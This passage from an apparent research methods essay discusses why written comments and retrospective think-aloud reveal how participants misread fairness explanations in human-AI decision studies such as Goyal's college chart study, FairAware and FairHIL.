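A score can show that people made worse decisions but usually not why. Goyal and colleagues asked participants for written reasons for some of their decisions, which suggest how the charts misled them. People who saw no chart judged colleges by their own knowledge, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". People who saw the chart often adopted the model's view, for instance writing that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". One participant who knew about the bias against women still agreed that a woman would repay late because she had more negatives than positives. Without the bar for gender, she would have had more positives. The participant apparently counted the bars without asking which ones belonged there, a mistake that a designer could try to prevent.

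Other participants trusted the model even after learning that it was biased. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A ratio would not distinguish this participant from one who had forgotten which colleges were for women, although the two would need different help.

The FairAware study had a similar gap. Verheyden and colleagues recorded every click and every time a participant hovered over an explanation, but these counts did not predict understanding. Someone may hover over a measure because they are curious or because they are lost, and the log doesn't distinguish between the two. A remark such as "I don't know what this means" would show that they were lost. In the earlier interviews, one person's remarks revealed that they took an overall score of 77% to mean that the system treated 77 out of 100 people fairly. A multiple-choice test would have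 revealed this misreading only if the researchers had anticipated it.

Comments also revealed a difference that the workload questionnaire had missed. HR employees and job seekers gave similar workload ratings, but 16 job seekers and only two HR employees wrote that they had felt overwhelmed. (The total in the paper is 22, so at least one of these counts must be wrong.)

Asking people to talk can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Buçinca and colleagues also gave the meal task to 11 people, mostly graduate students, who thought aloud while judging the meals. Eight of them preferred the explanations with similar meals, whereas most people who did the task online preferred the list of ingredients. If the 11 had shared the online participants' preferences, a result this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. The researchers suspect that talking made participants study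 the explanations more closely, as people had when predicting the AI's decisions. The students may also have had different tastes from the online participants.

Retrospective think-aloud avoids this problem. Loan officers could silently use FairHIL to look for a planted gap between groups, write down which group was disadvantaged and how they knew, and only then comment on a recording of the session. The researchers would score the written answers before hearing the comments, so that a persuasive explanation could not lead them to mark a wrong answer as correct.
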